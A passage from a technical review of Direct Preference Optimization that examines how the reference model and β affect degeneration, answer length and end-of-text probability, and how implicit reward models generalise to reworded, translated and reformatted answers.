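with α between 0 and 1. Rafailov and colleagues used it for film reviews, with four values of α from 0.05 to 1, but left it out of their comparisons on summaries and dialogue because its output there was mostly meaningless. One sample starts on topic, with "when an old woman was tripping the", before the repetition takes over. Both samples come from temperature 1, a setting that uses the model's probabilities unaltered. Even a healthy model can fall into loops at low temperatures, so loops at temperature 1 are stronger evidence of damage.

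The main text of the DPO paper cites this baseline's samples to show that DPO needs its weighting of pairs, while Liu and colleagues cite the same paper for the claim that removing the reference leads to degeneration. The baseline lacks both the weighting and the reference, so its samples can't show which absence is responsible. Its loss pushes down the rejected answer's log-probability just as hard at −400 as at −40. The DPO loss with a constant reference pushes less hard as the chosen answer's log-probability rises relative to the rejected answer's. A fair test of the reference has to keep this weighting, as Liu and colleagues did.

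### Lowering β until the model breaks

Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, one built on Mistral-7B and the other, Tulu-2-7B, on Llama 2. They used 64,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, which has four answers to each prompt, scored by GPT-4. The chosen answer was the one with the highest score, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other three. In every run, they trained for three passes over the data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs.

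They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 804 instructions on which GPT-4 compares the model's answer with one that GPT-4 wrote. The score is the percentage of wins, corrected for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. The table also gives ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

| β | Mistral score | Mistral ranking accuracy | Tulu score | Tulu ranking accuracy |
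|---|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

As β falls, quality improves up to a point and then drops quickly, while ranking accuracy keeps rising. The Tulu model at β = 0.005 could no longer write usable answers, yet its own probabilities ranked 68% of held-out pairs correctly. Its implicit reward ranked 75% correctly, close to the best value of 78% at β = 0.05. This result shows the earlier distinction between label likelihood and text likelihood in a real model. Choosing checkpoints by held-out preference loss therefore did not prevent this failure in the Tulu run.

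The differences between neighbouring rows are too small to support strong conclusions. A win rate of 15% on 804 prompts has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so scores of 16.06 and 16.25 are indistinguishable. The fall from 16.25 to 12.36 is roughly two standard errors of the difference. Tulu's collapse is large enough to be clear without this calculation.

DPO had little effect on a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, which scored 4.82 before training and between 4.75 and 5.89 for values of β from 0.1 down to 0.005. Liu and colleagues see the same trend as in the larger models, with a peak at 0.02, but the whole range is about one point. It is clearer that the model degenerated at 0.001. Degeneration therefore began between 0.01 and 0.005 for Tulu and between 0.005 and 0.001 for Qwen. Mistral got worse at 0.005 without collapsing, so a value of β that is safe for one model may make another degenerate.

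Lowering β weakens the reference's influence, but it also makes each pair keep affecting training for longer. A pair's weight falls to 0.05 at a relative margin of 29 nats when β = 0.1, but at 589 nats when β = 0.005. Either effect could have broken the Tulu model, and the sweep can't separate them.

Rafailov and colleagues had also varied β, from 0.05 to 5, in their film-review task. Every 100 steps, they measured the KL divergence from the reference and the true reward, which was defined by a sentiment classifier. DPO achieved more reward than the other methods at every level of divergence. However, the reference model had generated all the preference pairs, and the lowest β was ten times the value at which Tulu collapsed.

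### The model becomes reluctant to stop

Liu and colleagues compared each token's probability under the Mistral policy with its probability under the reference, averaged over the held-out answers. Most tokens became less probable. A small group changed far more than the rest, and this group grew as β fell. Some average log-probabilities dropped by 10, which is a 22,000-fold drop in probability.

Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-text token, which ends an answer, lost the most probability. It lost more at smaller β, and the answers generally became longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a preference for length. They also point out that a constraint on whole sequences does little to prevent extreme changes in single tokens.

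A KL penalty on sampled text would have the same weakness. Suppose the reference ends an answer with probability 90% at some position, and the policy practically never ends it there but keeps the relative probabilities of all other tokens. Each of those tokens is then ten times as probable as under the reference, so the divergence at that position is only 2.3 nats. At β = 0.01, this subtracts 0.023 from the reward. Even a slight bias toward longer answers in the reward model could outweigh that.

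### Removing the reference without changing the rest of the loss

For the Mistral model, Liu and colleagues then compared DPO with the same loss without a reference, and with a third loss whose reference is the starting model's probability for the answer without the prompt. As the earlier derivation shows, this reference distinguishes fluent text from gibberish but not relevant answers from irrelevant ones. They tuned β for each loss and reported the best result.

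| Loss | Best β | Score | Ranking accuracy | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205.0 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359.4 |
| no reference | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 744.5 |
| reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389.3 |

Removing the reference did not make the model produce gibberish. It scored five points higher than before training and ranked more held-out pairs correctly than the model trained with DPO. But its answers were twice as long as the DPO model's and more than three times as long as the starting model's.

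The printed examples show what the extra length looked like. Asked for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread, the model trained without a reference gave two lists of toppings, followed by remarks on versatility, serving suggestions, praise for Somali culture and an offer of further help. The model trained with DPO stopped soon after the last cooking step. Neither answer is reliable. The DPO answer gives "Cannoli" as another name for the bread, and the reference-free answer suggests topping it with qaat, a stimulant leaf.

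The end-of-text token again accounts for much of the difference. Training without a reference pushed the token's probability to more extreme values than DPO did, but the probability differed less between chosen and rejected answers. Much of the change was therefore common to both answers, and the contrastive loss would not correct this common part because it cancels in the margin.

The third loss nearly restored DPO's answer length, which suggests that a reference can help control length even if it isn't conditioned on the prompt. The comparison is confounded, though, because the third loss used β = 0.01 and the reference-free loss used β = 100. A reference-free run at β = 0.01 would be the most informative, because it would differ from the best DPO run only in the reference margins. The paper doesn't report a score for that run, but if the sweep included that β, the score was at most 12.84.

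The strength of the reference can also decide which method scores higher. ORPO, the reference-free method with an added text likelihood, scored 14.7 on the same benchmark in a comparable setting. This was higher than the 13.42 scored by Zephyr, an earlier model trained with DPO at β = 0.1, but lower than the score for DPO at β = 0.01.

### Why β = 100 worked best without a reference

The best β without a reference was ten thousand times the best β with one. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because higher entropy helps prevent degeneration. In their derivation, a constant reference amounts to an entropy bonus of size β.

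However, the derivation describes the optimum over all strings, and at β = 100 this optimum would be mostly gibberish unless fluent answers had a very large reward advantage. In the earlier illustration with strings of 20 tokens, they needed an advantage of 138β, or 13,800 at β = 100, to make up half of the output. The trained model wrote readable recipes, so it was far from the optimum, and the entropy bonus in the derivation explains little about its behavior.

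A likelier explanation, though still an untested inference, is that the loss saturates at a tiny margin, so training on each pair stops early. At β = 100, a pair's weight falls to 0.01 once the chosen answer leads by 0.046 nats, which makes it 5% more probable than the rejected one. At β = 0.01, the same fall would take a lead of 460 nats. The large β thus gives nearly full weight to pairs that the policy orders wrongly and almost none to the others. It also multiplies the gradient by a factor 10,000 times larger than at β = 0.01, but optimisers such as Adam mostly cancel constant factors. The rejected answer would therefore avoid the prolonged reduction in probability that ruined the unlikelihood baseline.

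Saturation would also explain the high ranking accuracy, because this loss trains on little except the order of the two answers. It could explain the length too. Before training, the Mistral model ranked 56.5% of held-out pairs wrongly. Longer answers tend to have lower total log-probabilities, so the chosen answer was probably the longer one in many of these pairs. A constant reference gives wrongly ranked pairs extra weight at first, as shown earlier, and at β = 100 it gives them nearly all the weight. Early training would then consist largely of pairs in which the longer answer was chosen.

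One could test this by replacing the logistic loss with $\max(0,-\Delta_\theta)$, whose gradient vanishes at almost the same point but which contains no β and cannot be interpreted as an entropy bonus. If the result again resembled the run at β = 100, saturation would be enough to explain it.

### A strong reference can break a model that it does not match

Liu and colleagues next kept the two policies and replaced their references with stronger models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (20.55 on AlpacaEval 2) and Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.40). The table covers the β values they tried with all three references, so only the reference changes along each row.

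| Policy and β | Reference: the starting model | Reference: Mistral-Instruct | Reference: Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 0.1 | 14.03 | 19.58 | 10.99 |
| Mistral, 0.01 | 16.25 | 17.18 | 15.37 |
| Mistral, 0.005 | 12.36 | 15.34 | 11.70 |
| Tulu, 0.1 | 9.38 | degenerate | 10.31 |
| Tulu, 0.01 | 7.86 | degenerate | 9.16 |
| Tulu, 0.005 | degenerate | degenerate | 3.29 |

The fourth row is the most direct evidence in this literature that a mismatched reference can cause degeneration. All three runs trained the Tulu policy from the same starting weights, with the same data and β. The policy improved when the reference was its own starting model or Llama-3-70B, but broke down when it was Mistral-Instruct. Mistral-Instruct is a much better language model than Tulu, so poor modelling of fluent text can't be the cause.

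The reference affects training only through the weights of the pairs, which become very uneven when the policy does not start as a copy of the reference. Suppose the reference margin exceeds the policy margin by 50 nats on one pair and falls short of it by 50 on another. At β = 0.1, the first pair starts with a weight of 0.993 and the second with 0.007. Training then concentrates on the pairs where the reference most strongly favours the chosen answer compared with the policy, and the weights of those pairs stay high until the policy has moved a long way. This may be part of why the Tulu model broke down. It can't be the whole explanation, because a larger β makes the weights even more uneven, yet Tulu did not break down with the same reference at β = 1 and β = 10, where it scored 7.85 and 7.61. Those scores are slightly below its starting score, so training with this reference did not improve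 the model at any β tested.

For the Mistral policy, by contrast, Mistral-Instruct was a better reference at all three values of β in the table. Its best result was 20.25, at β = 1, four points above the best result with the policy's own starting model. Llama-3-70B gave the best result for Tulu, 11.17 at β = 1, but the lead over 10.46 is well within the noise.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the policy, perhaps in architecture or pre-training data. Both Mistral models come from the same base model, and Tulu comes from Llama 2. The explanation is reasonable, but it is based on four model combinations, and they proposed it after seeing the results. They find it notable that DPO worked even though Llama 2 and Llama 3 use different tokenizers. The algebra would lead one to expect this, since the loss needs only one reference margin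 per pair, regardless of how the reference divides the text into tokens.

A stronger reference also plays a different role from a copy of the starting model. At large β, the loss raises the policy margin on each pair only until it reaches the reference margin, so the reference determines how far apart the policy places the two answers. The Mistral policy ended close to Mistral-Instruct's score and never exceeded it, which fits this account.

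Liu and colleagues also used their best DPO-trained Mistral model as the reference for a second run from the original weights. The reference scored 16.24, and the new policy scored 15.20 at β = 10 and 16.75 at β = 1. They take the second result as a sign that stronger references help, but the half-point gain over the reference is smaller than the noise. The β = 10 result does show that a large β keeps a policy close to its starting point only when that starting point is also the reference. If the reference is already better than the model in training, the original model can regain nearly all of the improvement even under a very large β.

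### References that favour the rejected answers

In 2026, Yang and colleagues deliberately corrupted a reference model by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of a set of UltraFeedback pairs. They used the corrupted model as both the reference and the starting point for training on the remaining pairs, whose labels they left intact. The comparison method was Constrained Preference Optimization, which adds a margin to the DPO loss. Scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

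| Share of pairs used for corruption | Reference favours the rejected answer | DPO | Constrained Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% of pairs | 17.23 | 27.60 |
| 30% | 56.9% of pairs | 15.48 | 27.35 |
| 40% | 60.1% of pairs | 15.98 | 24.34 |

Yang and colleagues say that DPO degrades when its reference is corrupted, and that it degrades more as corruption increases. The table supports the second claim only weakly, since the score rises slightly between 30% and 40% corruption. Testing the first claim requires a score for DPO with an uncorrupted reference. The paper reports one, 25.09, but it comes from an older GPT-4 judge that was no longer available for the corruption runs, which GPT-4.1 judged.

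The effect of changing the judge is visible in the scores for Constrained Preference Optimization, the paper's own method. It scored 26.57 under the old judge and 33.97 under the new one with what should be the same settings, although the mean answer length also differs between the two results. If 33.97 is the right baseline, the method lost between 6 and 10 points to the corruption, which is hard to reconcile with the description of it as robust. The drop for DPO could be larger than the 8 to 10 points that the printed numbers suggest, but there is no baseline under the same judge to check this against.

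The corrupted model was also the starting policy, so fine-tuning on poor answers would lower the score even if the reference had no effect. Two further runs would separate the effects, one starting from the clean model with a corrupted reference and one starting from the corrupted model with a clean reference.

The comparison between the two losses is better controlled, because they share a starting model, a reference and data. Yang and colleagues tracked the share of pairs on which the policy had improved on the reference but still preferred the rejected answer. This share rose from zero under both losses, then fell quickly under Constrained Preference Optimization. Under DPO, the policy stayed just short of preferring the chosen answer on many pairs. The added margin evidently kept the training signal on these pairs strong. The margin's exact size is unclear. The published formula uses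 the reciprocal of an answer's probability, which is about $10^{43}$ for an answer with log-probability −100. A margin that large would give every pair full weight throughout training and turn the loss into the unlikelihood baseline, so the experiments must have used a much smaller one.

Judging by average length, none of these DPO runs lost fluency. Their answers averaged about 1,894 to 1,958 characters, compared with 1,896 for DPO from the clean model. The rejected answers in UltraFeedback are readable text, and a model fine-tuned on them still gives gibberish a low probability. The corruption therefore tests what happens when a competent reference conflicts with the labels.

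Disagreement is common even without any corruption. With the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct as reference, Yang and colleagues counted 45.5% of pairs as violating their condition for DPO and RLHF to be equivalent. Yuan and colleagues found a similar share for their best reference. But the scale of the rewards in Yang and colleagues' count is questionable. The average reward difference divided by β is 0.20, so at β = 0.1 the difference is 0.02. In the Bradley-Terry model, this would mean that judges pick the better answer only 50.5% of the time. With realistically large differences, fewer pairs would violate the condition.

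### Ignoring the reference where it disagrees

Yuan and colleagues' Hybrid-DPO sets negative reference margins to zero. In their most careful comparison, this was the only difference between the two runs. Both started from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, used it as the reference, and made one pass over UltraFeedback with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and β = 0.01.

Hybrid-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 28.8% and won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO. Ranking accuracy, which the paper treats as a measure of success, rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. The win rates are better evidence, because the sweep by Liu and colleagues shows that ranking accuracy can rise while the answers get worse.

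Removing part of the reference therefore improved a real model. But the clipping never lowers a weight, so it also makes the training updates stronger overall. A slightly smaller β in ordinary DPO would do the same, and the search tried only β values of 0.01 and 0.1, so the gain might come from removing a misleading signal or from the stronger updates.

Some of the gain may come from longer answers. Clipping raises the weight of pairs in which the reference gives the rejected answer the higher probability, and these probably include many with a longer chosen answer. In the careful comparison, the raw win rate rose by 6.6 points and the length-controlled rate by 4.5. The gap was much wider with the full method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the raw rate rose from 31.4% to 47.9% but the length-controlled rate only from 35.1% to 38.9%. However, when Yang and colleagues tried the same clipping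 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the answers were shorter than with their own method, averaging 1,586 against 1,702. With GPT-4.1 as judge, clipping's length-controlled score was 23.86, ten points below their method's, but there was no ordinary DPO run under that judge for comparison.

Yuan and colleagues' main result is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across two model families and two benchmarks. It comes from a fuller version of the method, which also adds a fixed margin of 10 nats and uses a better reference, a model of the same family already trained with SimPO. On Llama-3-8B, removing this reference from the full method lowered the score from 34.7% to 29.3%, while removing the margin lowered it to 33.2%. A matched, stronger reference thus contributed about as much as the clipping, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' result for Mistral. However, there is no run of ordinary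 DPO with the better reference, so the clipping might add less once the reference is good.

### Updating the reference during training

Trust-Region DPO (TR-DPO), which Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed in 2024, updates the reference during training to keep it close to the policy. Yuan and colleagues included it among their baselines, which they compared by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

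| Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO (no reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned by Yuan and colleagues | 22.6 | 24.9 | 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1 | 36.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned by Yuan and colleagues | 24.3 | 31.8 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 46.7 | 46.0 |

TR-DPO beat fixed-reference DPO in all four settings, by 1.4 to 7.5 points. It also beat SimPO on the Llama models but not on the Mistral ones.

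Updating the reference removes a fixed reference's limit on the policy's total distance from the original model, because each new reference limits only the next stretch of training. When a copy of the current policy becomes the reference, every relative margin returns to zero and every weight to 0.5, even for pairs on which training had almost stopped. At β = 0.1, a pair whose weight had fallen to 0.01 after gaining 46 nats can gain another 46 before its weight falls to 0.01 again. If the policy has become more likely to produce endless answers or broken text, the new reference will be too. The benchmark scores show no sign that this happened in Yuan and colleagues' runs, which made only one pass over the data.

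### What each comparison holds fixed

Since the DPO loss on one-label data has no finite optimum, the learning rate and the number of steps help determine how far a policy drifts. A policy trained with a weak reference and a low learning rate might stay closer to its starting point than one trained with a strong reference and a high learning rate. None of the published comparisons varies reference strength and learning rate together.

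Liu and colleagues used one training recipe throughout, so differences in learning rate can't explain their results. But training time may differ between runs in the same table, because they saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and picked the one with the lowest held-out loss, which depends on β and on the reference. The choice of checkpoint probably matters little at β = 0.1, where their models scored 14.03 and 9.38, close to the 13.42 and 9.20 of the original Zephyr and Tulu 2 models. It could matter more near the β at which the models break down.

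The direct comparison of DPO and Hybrid-DPO is the best controlled, because it uses the same learning rate, β and number of passes for both, but it removes the reference from only some of the pairs. For their larger tables, Yuan and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each method with a small search, so the TR-DPO results don't isolate the effect of updating the reference. Yang and colleagues changed the reference and the starting policy together.

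### Warning signs

In several of the failures, measurable signs appeared before or alongside the loss of quality, but most of these signs also appear, more weakly, in successful runs.

| Sign | In runs that went badly | In runs that went well |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Without a reference, mean length rose from 205 to 745 | The best DPO run also rose, to 359 |
| Lower probability of ending the text | More extreme without a reference, and less different between chosen and rejected answers | The end-of-text token lost probability under DPO too, less so at larger β |
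| Extreme changes in a few tokens | The affected share of tokens grew as β fell | Present to a smaller extent at larger β |
| Ranking accuracy rises while quality falls | Mistral from β = 0.01 to 0.005: accuracy up from 60.5% to 70.4%, score down from 16.25 to 12.36 | From β = 0.02 to 0.01, accuracy rose and the score held steady |
| One word repeated to the end | The unlikelihood baseline, at temperature 1 | Not reported |

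A developer can compute ranking accuracy and held-out loss from the existing preference pairs alone, but has to generate answers with the model to notice that it has stopped ending them.

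## Tests of whether the model learned surface form or quality

The Tulu model that broke down at β = 0.005 still ranked 68% of held-out pairs correctly. It may have learned what makes an answer good, or only that chosen answers tend to be longer, to use bullet points or to contain certain words. Testing it on more pairs from the same dataset can't show which it learned, because the same surface features distinguish chosen from rejected answers in both the training and held-out pairs.

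Researchers alter the test answers to check whether a model learned quality or surface form. If they reword both answers in a pair but keep the meaning, a model that learned quality should still rank the pair correctly. If they change an answer's length or format but not its quality, such a model should give all versions about the same score.

### Reworded answers in a controlled test

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of turning a language model into a scorer. An explicit reward model, the kind used in RLHF, scores an answer by taking the inner product of a trained vector and a hidden embedding of the prompt and whole answer. An implicit reward model, the kind DPO trains, scores an answer by its implicit reward. Both kinds started from the same language models and learned from the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry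 loss. The reference for the implicit reward was a copy of the starting model.

In the controlled test, 80 training prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Chosen answers expressed agreement in one of four phrasings, such as "A truthful reply is yes". Rejected answers expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". After training, the researchers replaced these answers with new phrasings of the same meanings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

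| Answers | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | new | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded | training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Reworded | new | 100% | 1.9% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models were systematically ranking disagreement higher, not just failing to recognise the new words. The result was the same at other learning rates and at values of β from 0.005 to 0.1.

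The choice of phrases probably made the result more extreme. Two of the four rejected phrasings begin with "My", and so do both of the reworded chosen answers. Training had made "My" a less likely first word, so the reworded chosen answers would have lost reward at their first token. This is still surface-form learning, and the same overlap did not cause the same error in the explicit models. But there were only two reworded answers on each side, so the 2% figure is not an estimate for paraphrases in general.

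### How training on one word lowers its synonym

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by calculating how one gradient step on a pair changes the score of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They assume that the embeddings stay fixed and only the last layer learns. For an explicit model with learning rate η, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,w\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

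where $w$ is the pair's weight and $h$ the embedding of a prompt with its answer. The score rises if the new answer's embedding is closer to that of the chosen answer than to that of the rejected one. The particular words matter only through the embeddings, which tend to be similar for texts of similar meaning. In the controlled test the starting models already had suitable embeddings. A linear classifier fitted to the embeddings of the original answers ranked the reworded pairs correctly in every case for the instruction-tuned models, and in about 97% of cases for the others.

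For an implicit model, the change is a sum over all combinations of a token $a$ in the new answer and a token $b$ in the chosen answer, minus the same sum for the rejected answer. Each term is the inner product of the embeddings before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-p(a)-q(b)+\sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The distributions $p$ and $q$ are the model's next-token predictions at the positions of $b$ and $a$.

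Suppose that at both positions the model gives "yes" 50%, "sure" 40%, and spreads the other 10% over thousands of words. If the chosen answer contains "yes", the coefficient is 0.41 for "yes" in the new answer, −0.49 for "sure" and about −0.09 for a word that makes no sense there. Raising "yes" lowers its synonym more than an absurd word because the model gave the synonym much more probability. The rejected answer has the opposite effect and tends to raise the synonyms of its words. Both effects push a reworded pair towards the wrong order, which would also help to explain an accuracy below 50%.

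If the answers are single tokens, most of this cancels. Both tokens follow the same prompt, and the update changes the output vectors of those two tokens only. The log-probabilities of all tokens outside the training data then shift by the same amount, so their ranking never changes. Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem with these assumptions:

- The embeddings are fixed, and gradient descent uses a sufficiently small learning rate.
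- Every training answer is one token long.
- Both kinds of model are able to fit the training labels perfectly.
- The test answers are single tokens that appear in no training pair.

The implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is then exactly 50% at every point in training, with ties counted as half. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least the test pairs that the maximum-margin classifier on the training embeddings does. That could be all the test pairs or, if the embeddings are poor, very few.

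The theorem does not cover new prompts with familiar answers, where Im and Li have proved under similar conditions that implicit models can generalise well. The controlled test agrees with both results, since performance suffered only when the words were new. But real training also changes the embeddings. In the 2024 experiments on single prompts, this change caused "Yes" to gain probability when the model was trained to prefer "No" over "Never". So a real implicit model does learn something about words outside its data, though what it learns may be wrong.

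### Paraphrased and translated chat answers

The same researchers then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They tested the models on 200 held-out pairs and on three altered versions of those pairs, in which GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the answers with as little overlap in wording as possible, translated them into French, or translated them into Spanish. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, one had changed the meaning. Further tests used mathematics and code.

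| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models are less robust than explicit ones to changes of wording. The implicit models scored lower on all three altered versions of the answers, but they were already 10.6 points behind on the originals. The gap was 10.8 points after paraphrasing, and it narrowed to 2.9 and 5.0 points in the two translated versions because the explicit models lost more.

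It may be fairer to compare how much of its accuracy above chance each model loses. With paraphrasing, the implicit models lost 46% of it and the explicit models lost 26%, which supports the paper's conclusion. With translation into French, the implicit models lost 21% and the explicit models lost 42%, which does not support it. The paper also attributes the initial gap to wording, because held-out answers resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words. That explanation is possible, but it would make nearly any failure on held-out pairs count as sensitivity to wording.

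The difference was much larger in a second set of models, trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. The explicit and implicit models both scored about 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on the mathematics problems from RewardBench, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. The paper classifies the shift from RewardMATH to RewardBench as a change of wording, but the two collections may differ in other ways. The explicit models did slightly better on the RewardBench problems than on RewardMATH, so perhaps some surface feature separates right from wrong solutions in both.

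### New domains and new datasets

Implicit models did better than explicit ones when the domain changed, which counts against the simple view that explicit models learn quality and implicit models learn words. After training on chat, implicit models averaged 72.0% on the three mathematics and code sets, ten points above explicit models. When trained on mathematics and tested on code, implicit models scored 74.0% and explicit models 60.4%. Razin and colleagues do not establish why.

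Earlier evidence points the other way. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) used two Gemma models and one Mistral model to train implicit and explicit reward models on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on the other two and three more. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, which is about chance. On the other datasets it was more accurate in over 90%, by an average of 3 percentage points and a maximum of 7. With Gemma-7B trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, for example, the implicit model was more accurate on held-out pairs (75.3% to 71.7%) but less accurate on the other datasets (66.3% to 68.3%).

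The two papers conflict on one point. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on the reasoning part of RewardBench, the implicit model scored 71.7% and the explicit one 83.0%, the reverse of the later paper's result for mathematics and code. Their runs used about 100,000 pairs instead of 2,000 and a β of 0.03 instead of 0.01, and either difference might matter. But when they trained the same model on 22,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots, the implicit model scored higher on reasoning, 73.6% to 62.0%. The ranking evidently depends on the training data as much as on the type of scorer.

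Most of these dataset changes alter prompts, topics, wording and judges together, so they can't identify surface-form learning. Of two further, narrower tests, one moved from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles, and the other kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had a different model write the answers. The implicit model did worse in both.

The difference also affected the trained policy's output. Lin and colleagues used each scorer to label new answers from a Gemma-2B policy over two more rounds of DPO. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit scorer and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

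### Length and format

A new answer can also differ from the training answers in length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 against 75.7 tokens for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The trained policies wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and a smaller β made them longer still. The loss contained an ordinary reference, so a policy can exaggerate a slight length difference even when the loss has a reference. In Liu and colleagues' runs without a reference, the answers were even longer.

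The researchers then tested whether the implicit reward itself favours length. It had little or no correlation with length on the preference pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers the policy wrote. They interpret this as a length bias that appears only outside the training distribution.

However, part of that correlation comes from how the reward is computed. The implicit reward of an answer is β times the sum of its per-token log-ratios. On text sampled from the policy, these log-ratios are positive on average because their average is a KL divergence. If they average 0.1 nats and β = 0.1, sampled answers of 100 and 200 tokens have average rewards of 1 and 2, even if the policy has no preference for length. The correlation also appeared in models trained with a length penalty, whose answers stayed close to their original length, so the doubling of answer length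 is better evidence than the correlation.

The length penalty changes the loss on a pair to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and α sets the strength. Park and colleagues derive it by subtracting α per token from the reward. The same loss is ordinary DPO with a different reference, one proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\alpha|y|/\beta}$. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the new reference makes an answer with 80 extra tokens about 3,000 times less likely than the old one would, relative to the shorter answer. A suitable reference can thus counteract a surface feature, provided that the developer knows which feature to penalise.

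With the penalty, models trained at a small β wrote answers as short as those of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, even though the models had moved further from the reference in KL divergence. GPT-4 also preferred their answers more often, by up to nearly 20% on dialogue. Length and KL divergence were only weakly related across the runs, so keeping a policy near its reference does not reliably keep its answers to a normal length.

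The policies also seem to have learned length first. On dialogue, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass over the data. Its win rate peaked there, while the penalised run kept improving over two passes. A judge biased toward long answers could exaggerate the early peak. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO's training is sensitive to length, and reports that changing how the loss computes an answer's likelihood made answers 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance.

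*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2024) lists both style and length among the shortcuts that policies exploit under RLHF and DPO. To test for a preference for format, one can write each answer both in plain paragraphs and with headings and bullet points, then compare the scores. The choice of reference model could matter more for format than for length. A model of web prose assigns bullet points a lower probability than a model of chatbot answers does, so the two references would give different weights to a pair in which only one answer uses them.

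### When the source gives the answer away

In 2010 Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed noise-contrastive estimation, a method that fits a probability model by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. The classifier's formula includes the noise's known distribution. Almost any noise works with unlimited data, but in practice the noise should resemble the data, because a classifier that can separate the two by a crude feature learns little about the data's structure.

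Some preference datasets set much the same task. In Olmo 3's pairs, the label records whether the large or the small Qwen model wrote the text. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the distributions of the large and the small model. By Bayes' rule, the reward that best predicts the labels is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

up to a constant for each prompt. Quality affects this reward only so far as the two models differ in quality, and any habit of the large model counts equally. Substituting the reward into the formula for the optimum gives

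$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If β = 1 and the reference is the small model, which wrote the rejected answers, $p_-$ cancels and the policy reproduces the large model exactly. This is noise-contrastive estimation, with the reference as the known noise distribution. If the reference is constant, only the ratio of the large model's probability to $p_-$ remains. In the following invented example, the large model occasionally puts a short answer under six headings, and the small model almost never does.

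| Answer | Large model | Small model | Optimum, reference = small model | Optimum, constant reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 50% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Poor | 9.9% | 49.999% | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Six headings | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 98% |

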